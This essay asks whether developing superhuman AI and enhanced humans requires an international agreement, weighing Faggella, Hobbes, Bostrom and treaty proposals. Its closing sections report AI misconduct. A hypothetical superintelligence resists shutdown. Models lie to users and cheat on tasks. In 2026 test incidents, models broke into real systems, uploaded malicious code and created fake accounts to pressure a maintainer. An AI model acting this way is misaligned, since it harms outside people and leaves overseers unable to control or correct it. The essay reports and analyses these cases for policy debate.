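# Does the development of superhuman intelligence require an international agreement on humanity's path?

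## What is being asked, and the terms needed to answer it

Superhuman intelligence is intelligence, in a machine or an altered human, well beyond that of any person today. AI companies are openly trying to build it, and a smaller number of scientists and firms hope to approach it by connecting human brains to computers. Philosophers, political scientists and people in the AI industry disagree about whether states need an international agreement on where this development should lead, and about what would happen without one.

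The question is harder because no authority stands above states. A government that suspects its rival of building a dangerous machine has no police to call and must rely on its own spies, allies and army. People use intelligence to design weapons, break codes and run factories, so a state with far more of it than its neighbours might come to dominate them, by trade or by force. Writers dispute how closely intelligence and power are linked, but a government can fear coming second without being sure of the link. Daniel Faggella, founder of the business research company Emerj, expects in his essay *The International Governance of AI* that 15 to 40 years from now the struggle between states will become one over the trajectory of intelligence itself.

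Thomas Hobbes described the older half of this worry in *Leviathan* (1651), where he wrote of a state of nature, the condition of people with no common power to keep them in order. Two families farming on a frontier with no sheriff would both rather work on the harvest than guard their fences, but neither can count on the other, so both stand guard. Hobbes remarked that kings always live like this. Scholars of international relations call the same condition among states anarchy. They mean that no court or police force could make China or the United States return to an agreement on AI if it walked out. The term does not imply chaos, since states trade, keep most of their treaties and are usually at peace.

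### Building machines and enhancing people

Strong AI, also called artificial general intelligence or AGI, is AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as capable humans. A system would qualify if a company could give it a drug trial to design one day and a year's accounts to audit the next, and get back work as good as its own specialists produce. A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays. Superintelligence is intelligence far above that of the best humans in almost every field. A single superintelligent system would outclass the leading virologists at virology and the leading generals at strategy. An enhanced human could in principle be superintelligent too, but the word normally refers to a machine.

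The other route is to enhance people. A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that links the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or sending signals into it. One kind of implant lets a paralysed person move a cursor on a screen by trying to move a hand, which is far from superhuman thought. Enthusiasts imagine much greater enhancement. Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist who directed an artificial-brain project in China, described to Vice a grain of sand in which every atom held one bit of information and switched a trillion times a second. He roughly estimated that the grain would have about a billion times the computing power of a human brain, and said that a newborn baby with the grain added to its brain would no longer be human.

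A transhuman is a human enhanced well beyond the present range, such as a physicist whose implant lets her remember a whole library but who otherwise lives and ages like anyone else. A posthuman is a being, descended from humans or built by them, whose abilities are no longer human. De Garis's baby would be one. *Cosmos-Politanism*, by the political theorists Duncan Bell and Apolline Taillandier, describes another, which the British crystallographer J. D. Bernal imagined in 1929. Bernal thought that people would eventually join their brains electrically into a "multiple individual", a single being made of many minds. It would be nearly immortal, because new minds could keep joining it without any break in its sense of self.

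The two routes can also overlap. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) mentions a "transcending upload", a biological mind transferred to a computer and then enhanced until it becomes superintelligent. Such a mind would be hard to classify as a machine or a person. De Garis, in *The Artilect War*, predicts that people who oppose godlike machines will refuse to make this distinction, because a brain with enough artificial parts will look to them much like the machines they fear. A treaty that banned artificial superintelligence but ignored implants might therefore satisfy fewer of its supporters than its drafters expected.

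### Limits, shares and destination

"An agreement on humanity's path" could mean several things, and people who argue about it often mean different ones. An agreement on limits settles what nobody may build, for example by barring any company or army from training an AI system above a certain size. An agreement on shares settles who gets the power and the gains, including who controls the most capable systems and which countries receive part of the income from them. An agreement on destination settles what humanity should become, such as whether people stay roughly as they are, merge with their machines, or make way for successors.

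Limits and shares are familiar topics in AI policy. *International AI Governance*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, lists the main themes of its field as sharing AI's benefits, mitigating its risks and preventing war. The first theme concerns shares, and states would mitigate many of the risks by agreeing on limits. None of the three themes is specifically about destination.

An imaginary country, moderately rich and largely devout, has no advanced AI laboratory. Its government receives a draft treaty with two articles. Article 1 forbids everyone to build superintelligence until inspectors can show that people would be able to control it. The government accepts this article because it could not build superintelligence anyway and would fear a foreign one. Article 2 commits the parties to guide humanity towards a gradual union with machines and to spend public money on brain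 implants. The government rejects this article because most of its citizens believe that God gave human beings their form. In the country next door, people are eager for brain implants. Their government also accepts Article 1, since it thinks present methods are unsafe, but it would reject any clause that kept humanity biological for ever. The two countries want opposite futures, but both can fully comply with Article 1.

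The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1963. They disagreed about how all of humanity should live, but they still signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.

Questions about limits, shares and destination overlap. A ban on superintelligence with no end date rules out every future that depends on superintelligence, so it partly decides the destination. Negotiations over limits can also fail because of disputes over shares, if countries without advanced AI suspect that the ban mainly protects the lead of those that have it. Even so, the claim that humanity must agree on its path or fight over it requires showing that states need a common destination, and showing that they need common limits is not enough.

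### A century of plans for the species

People were arguing about humanity's destination before anyone had built an electronic computer. Bell and Taillandier trace transhumanism, a body of thought that seeks radical human improvement through science and technology, to Britain after the First World War, and find that most of its leading figures also had a plan for world politics. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, whose *Daedalus* appeared in 1924, wanted humanity to take control of its own evolution. He welcomed the League of Nations as an early sign of planetary organisation, and speculated that biologists might one day weaken the passions behind nationalism by engineering human emotions. Bernal put his hopes in the Soviet Union and in an "aristocracy of scientific intelligence".

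Bernal also saw the danger that drives the present debate. He thought that if humanity split into enhanced and unmodified people, the enhanced would probably dominate the others or wipe them out. His remedy was to separate the two groups by having most people move into space. The Earth might then become a human zoo, run so cleverly that its inhabitants never noticed.

Later transhumanists kept much of the ambition but changed the politics. Julian Huxley, the first head of the United Nations' cultural agency UNESCO, popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s. He blamed war largely on humanity's division into nation-states and hoped that education and exchange would produce a single world culture. Fereidoun Esfandiary, an Iranian-American futurist who believed in the 1970s that people were already transhumans, expected computer networks to make governments unnecessary. The libertarian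 philosopher Max More wanted no common plan. He looked forward to new species branching off from *Homo sapiens* and to space settlements beyond the reach of any state.

Although these writers disagreed with each other, nearly all of them trusted some vanguard to see where humanity ought to go. Bell and Taillandier find that this vanguard was at first scientists, then entrepreneurs and advanced computer systems. The early visions involve little hard bargaining between governments that want different things. Because that bargaining is the difficult part of reaching an agreement between states, these visions are poor models for one.

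The political scientist Francis Fukuyama attacked the whole project. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) he argued that biotechnology might alter human nature, and that equal rights rest on that shared nature. He wanted states to regulate the technology at home first and extend the rules internationally later. In the terms above, he was asking for limits, and the destination he had in mind was that humans remain human. Bell and Taillandier report that he later called transhumanism "the world's most dangerous idea".

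De Garis had by then been predicting a war over the matter for more than a decade. He wrote the first version, *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990), in 1989. *The Artilect War*, his fuller account, divides humanity into three groups: Cosmists, who want to build "artilects" (artificial intellects) trillions of trillions of times more capable than people; Terrans, who want to stop them; and Cyborgs, who want to become artilects themselves. The Terrans plan to strike first because they think the machines will be too strong to fight if they wait too long. The Cosmists understand this reasoning and arm themselves. De Garis predicts that the resulting war will kill billions of people late in this century.

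There is little reason to trust the numbers behind this. De Garis projects his death toll by extending a curve through the Napoleonic Wars (1 million dead), the First World War (20 million) and the Second (50 to 100 million). He bases his forecast of the machines on the growth of computer chips, which he expected to let a handheld device store a trillion trillion bits by about 2020. That did not happen. He also measures the gap between artilects and people by switching speed, although he grants that the supercomputers of his day had nearly reached the brain's speed without coming close to its intelligence.

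De Garis mentions rivalry between states, and says that the American and Chinese defence ministries cannot risk letting each other get ahead. But he also thinks that a global government will probably exist by the middle of the century, and in his scenario the Terrans seize it in a coup. Anarchy between states has more or less ended by then, yet people still kill one another over humanity's destination. He used to ask his audiences whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk of extermination, and they usually split between 60–40 and 40–60. People who attend such talks are not a representative sample of the world, but a similar split worldwide would make a common destination very hard to negotiate.

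Bostrom defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level", which can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its territory, such as taxation. Examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine that nobody could resist. The definition also covers a world without a ruler if all advanced cultures hold fundamentally the same values, or if everybody follows and enforces one sufficiently detailed moral code.

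All these arrangements could solve coordination problems that independent states may be unable to solve, above all arms races. The obvious danger is that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it. But a singleton does not require everyone to want the same future. Bostrom allows for one that, like a liberal state, guarantees security and a few other background conditions and leaves an enormous variety of people to pursue their own goals. That would amount to limits on a world scale. He also touches on shares. A state or group that gained a decisive lead through superintelligence might become a singleton and take what it liked, whereas a singleton formed beforehand could spread the benefits more fairly.

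Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. His main historical evidence is the long growth of human organisation from bands of hunter-gatherers to nation-states and international bodies. We can't tell from this trend when a singleton would form. His two most ambitious examples of limited world government, the League of Nations and the United Nations, each came out of a world war, which is not reassuring.

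### AI in late 2026

In mathematics, AI has moved from failure to success on the most famous open problem within a few months. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how an employee asked the company's AI model, Claude, to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function closely tied to the prime numbers. As of August Claude had failed, though it had improved a known result on a related problem. The next month an internal OpenAI model settled a different problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids, as Scientific American reported in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. This was only the second of the seven million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems to be solved. Then, on 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that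 he had found with Claude (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct, after several independent checking programs had accepted it. Alpöge had guided Claude for months, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres 2026), and there is still no version of the proof that a human can comfortably read.

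The same family of models is less dependable across ordinary work, which the definition of strong AI depends on. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business professor Ethan Mollick (2026) judged Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. Told to launch a business, Fable screened 22 ideas and built a demonstration of one from the public agendas of 201 local governments. Told to recreate a famous poetry course, it produced an accurate but joyless website and did not detect that anything was wrong. At the research group Epoch AI, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models some of the group's own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them as they would a colleague. The leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged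 65%. In November OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra, which its announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, calls a frontier model "for your hardest projects". Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, then tested both new models and four others. The two new models top Epoch's general index of AI capability, but none of the six met Epoch's standard for an employee.

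## The argument that nations must unite or fight

Daniel Faggella has called since 2013 for a worldwide discussion of what humanity should turn itself into, and he gives his reasons in an essay for Emerj. He wrote it after Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, a deal he saw as the start of an open contest over who should build superintelligence. He expects the contest to become an arms race unless people deliberately try to avoid one.

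He predicts that extremely powerful AI will become viable in about 2040 to 2060, and that brain implants will begin to extend people's thinking and feeling over the same years. He thinks humans matter morally because they have rich consciousness and can understand and create. He therefore believes that a being that could understand far more would matter enormously, and that its arrival would be the most consequential event the Earth has seen. He also thinks something will eventually replace humanity, since every species either dies out or evolves into another. He regards technology as a kind of sped-up evolution that people may be able to slow and guide but cannot stop.

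He holds that people always do whatever serves their own aims, a doctrine called psychological egoism. In his view, nations and companies want power that no rival can challenge, so they will race for any technology that could provide it. A war fought with AGI, autonomous weapons, engineered diseases and nuclear bombs might kill everyone. If someone won the race, they might found the last human empire.

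Faggella extends the argument in a companion essay, Emerj's *The SDGs of Strong Artificial Intelligence*, named after the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. He imagines some countries banning brain enhancement, others upgrading as many of their citizens as they can, and still others trying to build superintelligence. He writes that such a world "would inevitably lead to conflict".

### The argument step by step

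Put in order, with the kind of agreement that each premise supports, the argument runs as follows:

1. Superhuman AI and greatly enhanced humans will become possible within decades. (Limits and destination alike, since without this there is nothing to agree on.)
2. People, and the states they run, always act in their own interest. (Limits.)
3. With no authority above them, states will therefore race for these technologies and try to dominate one another. (Limits, and also shares.)
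4. A war between states armed with these technologies could wipe out humanity. (Limits.)
5. Only a deliberate global effort is likely to prevent that war. (Limits.)
6. Something will eventually replace humanity, and people can influence what it is. (Destination.)
7. That choice matters more than any other people will make. (Destination.)
8. Countries that steer towards different futures will come into conflict. (Destination.)

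Conclusion: humanity must agree on where intelligence is heading, and govern the way there, or it will fight.

Someone who accepts the premises about racing and war has good reason to want limits, but need not also want a shared destination. The claims about humanity's successors raise the stakes but do not imply that there will be a war. People can think it supremely important which religion is true and still tolerate neighbours who disagree. The case for a shared destination therefore depends almost entirely on the claim that countries with different futures will clash.

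Faggella supports that claim partly with an argument about power. If some nations enhance their citizens and others refuse, he expects the enhanced to end up with tremendous power over everyone else. This worry is reasonable, but it has little to do with humanity's destination. Suppose a country's implants let its engineers design missiles twice as fast. Its neighbour would have cause for alarm whatever it believed about human destiny, and it would feel safer with a limit on military implants or a supply of its own. If the implants only made people calmer and happier, the neighbour might disapprove strongly, but nobody would be more able to attack it.

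He also expects nations, political parties and religious groups to struggle over which future to pursue. Moral outrage can cause wars, and de Garis built his whole forecast on it. But Faggella says he has drawn on the Peace of Westphalia, which in 1648 ended thirty years of war in the Holy Roman Empire, fought partly over religion. The negotiators agreed on limits that let Catholic, Lutheran and Calvinist rulers live side by side without sharing a faith.

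### A map, inspectors and five steps

Faggella wants a global body with two functions, which he calls steering and transparency. To steer, it would keep a "living map" of the good and bad futures humanity might move towards, and revise it as knowledge and opinion changed. The public and national leaders would both have to support it. The body would also try to direct the world's research towards the preferred futures, which he thinks would save countries from repeating one another's experiments.

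Transparency means setting standards for the lawful development and use of AI and brain technology, and catching those who break them. A global task force would detect and deter stockpiling, aggression and reckless development. Faggella expects the rules to be much more complicated than those against the spread of nuclear weapons. He doubts that anyone could trace the code on every computer, especially those not connected to a network, so inspectors would have to watch for indirect signs of forbidden work, which he does not specify.

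The plan for reaching agreement has five steps and works backwards from the distant future:

1. Choose humanity's ultimate goals and values.
2. Sort scenarios for the next 100 to 200 years into preferable and non-preferable ones.
3. Do the same for the next 20 to 60 years.
4. Work out which policies and international norms would have to be in place now.
5. Decide what individuals, nations and organisations should each do.

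If delegates followed Faggella's steps strictly, this order would delay the easiest agreements until the hardest were settled. Many governments might accept today that no AI system should be able to launch a nuclear weapon by itself. They could agree on that without first deciding whether the galaxy should one day be full of conscious machines. Faggella does say that people would need to repeat and adjust the process constantly, which might allow some practical rules to be adopted early.

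He would start with measures that are easier to picture, such as automatic translation, student exchanges and freer communication between Americans and Chinese. He also wants more democracies because he believes they go to war less often, though he admits this may be a Western bias. He worries that tyrannical governments would use the exchanges for propaganda and spying.

Faggella concedes that agreement on preferable futures is "probably impossible", as is agreement on how to regulate the technology. He also concedes that the technology may develop faster than any bureaucracy can respond, and that nobody can really forecast its risks and opportunities, which is in tension with his wish for a map of the future. United government may be impossible without a war, he accepts, and might still be impossible afterwards if anyone survived. He allows that ungoverned competition might produce a more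 capable AI, better able to survive and to populate the galaxy, and says that nobody can tell which path would lead to more suffering. If that is right, we cannot decide whether to coordinate by appealing to the enormous moral importance of humanity's successors.

In the companion essay, Faggella expects the countries with the strongest technology to oppose international governance, or to demand permanent seats if it comes anyway. He expects weaker countries to support governance and ask for slower development so that they are not left behind. The governments whose consent matters most would therefore have the least reason to agree. He calls the hope for international governance "unreasonably optimistic", but thinks it is worth pursuing because many people once thought the United Nations was impossible too.

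By the end of the main essay, Faggella has given up on persuading everybody to share one moral goal, which he calls "literally impossible". He asks instead for an international order that accepts human selfishness, brings broad benefits and guards against selfish motives. Such an order would set limits and share benefits, and a government could support it without wanting any particular successor to humanity. Faggella is still interested in what comes after humanity, however. In *Brad Carson*, an episode of his later podcast about relations between the United States and China over AGI, he talks to a former congressman and defence official. The podcast's standing theme is how people should define and create a "worthy successor" to humanity. A government that wants no successor would be wary of negotiations that started from that question.

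### Fear is enough

Faggella bases his prediction of an arms race on the claim that people are always selfish. That claim is doubtful, because people give kidneys to strangers and soldiers throw themselves on grenades to save others. An egoist can reply that these people were only doing what they most wanted, but then "self-interest" covers every action, so the theory can't predict an arms race or any other particular behavior.

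The thinker he cites for it, Nayef Al-Rodhan, holds a more complicated view. Writing on a University of Oxford politics blog, Al-Rodhan describes an "emotional amoral egoism" in which emotions and circumstances shape how people behave, and declines to reduce human nature to one predominant trait. In openDemocracy's *Symbiotic Realism and Just Power*, he also rejects the view of world politics as a purely rational contest in which one side's gain is another's loss. Hobbes is a doubtful authority for egoism too, since scholars now widely reject the old view that he built his moral theory on it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy*.

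Faggella's argument can do without it. Hobbes, in *Leviathan*, lists three causes of quarrel. Competition makes people attack for gain, distrust (which he calls "diffidence") makes them attack for safety, and glory makes them attack over slights to their reputation. Even people with very little selfishness can attack out of distrust. A farmer who is content with his own land knows that some people enjoy conquest, but he cannot tell which of his neighbours do. If he only defends himself, the conquerors will take other farms one by one until they are too strong for him. He therefore has a reason to overpower his neighbours first, including the peaceful ones, who are reasoning the same way about him.

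A philosophy course at Pomona College describes this as a dilemma in which people are insecure whatever they do, because gathering power alarms everyone else and having none leaves them at the mercy of those who do. Political scientists call the version between states the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. Two governments might both prefer to spend on hospitals and still both pay for enormous AI projects, because neither can see what the other is doing in its data centres. How often real governments are caught in this way depends on what they can observe and what they lose by waiting.

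Faggella's remedy also has a better chance if states are driven by fear rather than selfishness. Perfectly selfish states would keep an agreement only while it benefited them, and would leave as soon as they thought they could win. Frightened states may keep one if they can see that others are keeping it too. Hobbes thought that where no common power exists, a promise to act later becomes void "upon any reasonable suspicion", because whoever keeps it first exposes himself to his enemy. A modern political scientist would call part of this a commitment problem, in which others do not believe a promise because its maker will later gain by breaking it. Inspectors can reduce suspicion by reporting what is in a data centre, but a map of the year 2150 cannot, so the transparency half of Faggella's plan does far more for peace than the steering half.

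One reading of Hobbes lends some support to the claim about clashing futures. In *On Silviya Lechner*, a reply to critics of her book on Hobbes and international relations, Lechner argues that conflict stems from the diversity of human ends. People want power as a means to their different goals, and their pursuit of it makes the conflict worse. If so, disagreement about humanity's future could matter a good deal. But Hobbes's solution was a common power strong enough to make people keep their covenants, and people under that power could still want different things.

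### Kings, gladiators and equals

If "fight" means war as Hobbes defined it, two states are fighting whenever each is known to be ready to attack, even if no one fires a shot. He compared war to bad weather, which consists of a tendency to rain over many days as well as the showers themselves. Kings, he wrote, stand like gladiators with their weapons, meaning forts, frontier guns and spies, pointed at each other. Yet he thought this posture did not bring the misery that individuals would suffer without a government, because kings protect the industry of their subjects, who go on farming, trading and building ships.

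"We unite or we fight" is much less alarming if fighting can mean a century of spying and expensive armies. The United States and the Soviet Union were at war in Hobbes's sense for more than forty years. Faggella's argument depends on a worse kind of conflict, and borrowing the phrase "state of nature" does not show that it would occur. *The Domestic Analogy Revisited*, an article by the legal scholar David Grewal, points out that Hobbes worried less about anarchy between states than between individuals, partly because states are better able to defend themselves. Monthathip, in *International anarchy?*, objects more broadly that modern scholars read their own concepts of international politics into Hobbes.

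Weapons are the better support for Faggella's fear. Hobbes's kings could fight on the frontier while their subjects kept farming, but a nuclear war would destroy the farms and cities too. Hobbes's reassurance about states had weakened badly by the middle of the twentieth century. Faggella can reasonably argue, without relying on Hobbes, that AI-designed weapons would weaken it further.

Hobbes's account of individuals also fits states poorly because it assumes rough equality. He thought people were roughly equal because even the weakest can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others. From this "equality of ability", he wrote, comes "equality of hope in the attaining of our ends", so two people who want the same field will fight over it because each thinks he can get it. States have never been equal in this way, and a small state like Luxembourg does not hope to conquer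 France.

Equality between states might even keep the peace. Jaede (2015), in *Nature and Artifice in Hobbes's International Political Thought*, notes that the armed borders Hobbes took as evidence of hostility may also deter attack. People cannot make themselves invulnerable, but states can build fortresses and armies until none of them expects an easy victory. Jaede calls this an artificial equality and argues that it discourages war, whereas the natural equality of individuals leads to conflict. This is an interpretation of Hobbes, not evidence of how modern states behave, but it helps to show how a large lead in intelligence could upset the equality between states.

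Two nuclear powers with AI of about the same quality could each ruin the other, so they would spy, arm and avoid a direct war. If one of them then made a discovery that would put it far ahead in two years, its rival might attack while it could still do serious damage, because it may be helpless later. If the rival held back, the leader might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all its rivals combined. The leader's AI could then find the other side's missiles and disable them before launch. With no hope of winning, the weaker state might accept the leader's terms without a battle.

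War and domination are therefore different predictions that call for different precautions. War is most likely while the weaker side can still hope to stop the stronger, so governments that fear war need to slow sudden changes in the balance of power and make them visible. Once the weaker side loses that hope, domination becomes likely. Governments that fear this need a guaranteed share of the power or the benefits before anyone pulls ahead. Faggella predicts both a catastrophic war and a final empire, but treats them as the same danger. One could follow the other, but "unite or fight" leaves out the possibility that some nations will submit. It also leaves open who would unite them, which could be a conquering state acting as Bostrom's singleton.

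Jaede explains that, in Hobbes's theory, when a state is destroyed in war, most of its people survive by submitting to the victor. The victor gains subjects and so has a reason to treat them tolerably. A conqueror whose machines did most of the work and the fighting would gain much less from human subjects. It is disputed whether any lead in AI could become that large, and Faggella offers no evidence that it could.

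### Does the effort have to be global?

Faggella writes that "only deliberate global effort is likely to deter overt conflict". If an arms race happens when nobody tries to prevent one, preventing it obviously takes deliberate effort, so he needs to show that the effort can come before a disaster. Analysts at Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs, doubt that it can. They describe cooperation on AI as "near impossible" at present, and think that a durable system may emerge only from a crisis, when doing nothing is clearly worse than coordinating. Early talks would still be useful in that case, since governments would have a draft ready when they wanted one.

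*Global, selective, or both?*, a 2026 paper on cooperation in AI governance, makes a better case for global agreements, arguing that only they can prevent an arms race in AI-powered weapons, because if even one country starts to develop these weapons, others have an incentive to follow. This is persuasive for weapons that almost any army could buy or build, such as cheap autonomous drones. It is weaker for systems that only a few companies and governments can afford to train, because most countries could not start that race.

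An agreement can also survive when a country refuses to join. France stayed out of the 1963 test ban and tested in the atmosphere until 1974, and China did so until 1980, but the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain kept to it. Those three already had large arsenals and could still test underground, so French and Chinese tests did not put them in much danger. A single outsider with superintelligence might seriously endanger the members of an agreement, so even a narrow one would have to include everyone close to building it.

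Smaller groups have therefore attracted some interest. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) describes traditional arms control as ill-suited to AGI and proposes models such as an "AI cartel" that would distinguish military from civilian uses. The leading countries might accept a cartel more readily than a world council, and it could lower the risk of war. But it could also raise the risk of domination, and countries outside it would have good reason to fear that its members had stopped racing one another in order to rule everyone else.

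Faggella's premises therefore support only the narrower conclusion that states able to build dangerous systems need some assurance about what the others are doing. They might get it from a treaty among a few of them, from mutual deterrence, or from a global body, and he does not compare these options.

### If strong AI comes early

Faggella's dates now look late for AI. In the Club of Rome's *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), the futurist Jerome Glenn expected humanity to face an intelligence greater than its own "possibly within five to ten years", or between 2030 and 2035. A year later, AI has helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, though the leading models still fall short of Epoch's standard for an employee. Strong AI before 2040 is at least a serious possibility.

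There is no obvious reason to expect brain enhancement to arrive at the same time as superhuman AI. Better AI may help to design implants, but surgeons still have to implant them and doctors have to monitor patients for years to see what goes wrong. Faggella treats the two technologies as a single problem with a single arrival date. If AI comes a decade or two earlier, it will already have changed the world by the time the first greatly enhanced humans appear, and today's states may no longer be able to set the terms of their arrival.

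The sooner superhuman intelligence is expected, the more urgent the fear of a rival's lead becomes and the less practical Faggella's procedure is. His nearest scenarios cover the next 20 to 60 years, so on Glenn's estimate a superhuman intelligence could arrive before the period delegates would be discussing. Glenn counted two UN resolutions and three Security Council sessions on AI, as well as national laws and a Council of Europe treaty, and complained that none of them dealt with AGI. A government that took his estimate seriously would probably start with limits on the most dangerous systems and leave the distant goals for later.

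### A treaty against war itself

Elias Carayannis and John Draper propose a Universal Global Peace Treaty that would restrain war itself, whatever technology states used to fight it. In an early version of the proposal, *Optimising Peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, Draper (2020) distinguishes two dangers: a state might use a superintelligence to conquer the world, or the superintelligence might go to war on its own behalf. He also fears that a country might launch a pre-emptive war against a superintelligence emerging elsewhere.

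The treaty would formalise the peace that already exists between most states. Its parties would promise never to declare or wage war on one another. They would also promise to take complaints to the United Nations, teach peace in their schools, and record deaths from armed conflict so that everyone could see whether they were falling. An optional protocol would commit them to settling civil wars by negotiation. Carayannis and Draper suggest that the treaty take effect once 40 UN members have ratified it, and they have drafted a separate convention against cyberweapons and weapons based on AGI or superintelligence.

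Carayannis and Draper expect the treaty to work partly by reassuring rivals. A state that signs it and complies gives evidence of peaceful intentions, which should make a pre-emptive attack less tempting. They also hope that concern for reputation would draw states into the treaty and keep them there. Historical research on the 1949 Geneva Conventions found that British and American officials had doubts about some of the rules but cared about world opinion and about being seen as civilised. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because the Conventions regulate how states treat prisoners, the wounded and civilians in wartime, and signing them did not require any government to give up a chance to dominate the world.

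States also made a very similar promise in the UN Charter of 1945, which requires members not to threaten or use force against one another. Draper nevertheless counts 63 conflicts since 1946 that each killed more than 25,000 people, nearly 30 million in total. He thinks the Charter is too weak as a symbol of peace, and that a breakthrough in nuclear fusion, which he expected between 2025 and 2035, could give the world an occasion to do better. His precedent is the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to ban atomic weapons and put atomic energy under UN control. That plan failed, and it is hard to see why plentiful energy would make a government less afraid of its rival's AI.

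The weakest step in the argument is Carayannis and Draper's hope that a superintelligence would take the treaty as evidence that humanity wants peace, and would hesitate before fighting for a state or for itself. A machine that cared about human wishes could learn from almost any library that people prefer peace, so it would learn little from the treaty. If it did not care, it would have no reason to act on what it learned. They reply that it might see itself as part of a community of nations and wish to avoid disgrace, or might fear retaliation. But disgrace and retaliation restrain those who need other people's cooperation, and a superintelligence strong enough to conquer the world would need very little of it.

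The treaty has one real advantage over Faggella's plan, because states don't have to agree on a destination. Countries that want opposite futures could still promise not to attack each other. But Draper concedes that the strategy doesn't work for non-state actors, and Faggella's race includes companies as well as governments. The treaty is also meant to prevent war, and a state might dominate others without one. If its AI won every important market and designed weapons that no one dared to face, it could dictate terms to the world while keeping its promise never to attack.

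## The case for a treaty against building superintelligence

Some supporters of a treaty worry less about who builds superintelligence first than about the system itself. Alex Sobel, a Labour member of the British Parliament, told fellow MPs in September 2026 that a superintelligence in Britain would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. He was describing loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them.

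The fear of superintelligence comes from how developers build AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) explain in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that engineers do not write a model's behaviour line by line. A training process adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers or more until the model's outputs score well. Nobody can reliably identify a model's goals from those numbers or edit them to give it new ones. Even if a model behaves well in tests, developers cannot be sure how it would act in situations the tests left out.

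Suppose a company trained a superintelligence to raise the output of its factories. Switching it off would reduce output, so it would have a reason to prevent a shutdown, and it would plan better than the people attempting one. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think such a system might kill people deliberately, for example to stop them from building a competitor, or as a side effect of pursuing a goal that gave no weight to human survival.

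Their main evidence for this, which they don't present as proof, is that developers have not yet solved much easier problems. Users can still trick models into giving forbidden answers, and models cheat on tasks and lie to users despite efforts to train them not to. They also cite a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. These estimates are guesses, since no one has built a superintelligence before, but many of the respondents know the technology well.

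### A race with no safe winner

Building superintelligence first would protect a country from a rival's victory but not from loss of control. An uncontrollable machine built in California would endanger Americans as much as Chinese people. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, concludes that no country has an interest in anyone, itself included, building such a machine. Rivals could therefore agree to stop without trusting each other's motives or wanting the same future.

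Some invented numbers show how much this changes. Suppose a government values being the only owner of a superintelligence it controls at +100, a world without superintelligence at 0, and loss of control at −1,000. Its rival has stopped. If the government secretly builds the machine anyway, and *p* is the chance that it loses control, it can expect

100 × (1 − *p*) − 1,000 × *p* = 100 − 1,100*p*.

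If *p* is zero, cheating is worth 100, and only the fear of getting caught would prevent it. At 5%, cheating is still worth 45. At 10%, it is worth −10, so the government would keep its promise even if nobody were watching. The break-even point is about 9%. Different values would move that point, but the more a government fears loss of control, the less it expects to gain by cheating.

Leaders who put the risk at 1% would still see superintelligence as a race worth winning. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Donald Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Miotti's claim about national interests holds only for governments that think the risk is fairly high, and whether enough governments would come to think so is a separate question.

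### What the 2026 break-ins show

In 2026, AI models broke into real computer systems during safety and security tests. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between 30 July and 9 September. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* says that testers had told the Claude models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*.

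The UK government's AI Security Institute had a similar incident in July. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* describes how Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often, although it often said when asked separately that such an attack would be harmful.

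That replay is the best evidence here for the loss-of-control argument. Mythos 5 could recognise the harm and still attack, so teaching a machine what people value may not be enough to make it act on those values. The break-ins also involved models from three companies, which makes it harder to blame one company's methods.

However, these incidents fit only the first half of the definition of loss of control. The models acted against their developers' wishes, but people could still correct them. Testers had asked the models to hack, and the models did so in the wrong place. Anthropic judged that they had been reckless and had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but found no attempt at concealment in its four cases. The British institute had switched off the safeguards against cyberattacks. Newer Claude models attacked less often in its replays, which suggests that training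 can help. But they also said more often that they were being tested, which may be why they behaved better.

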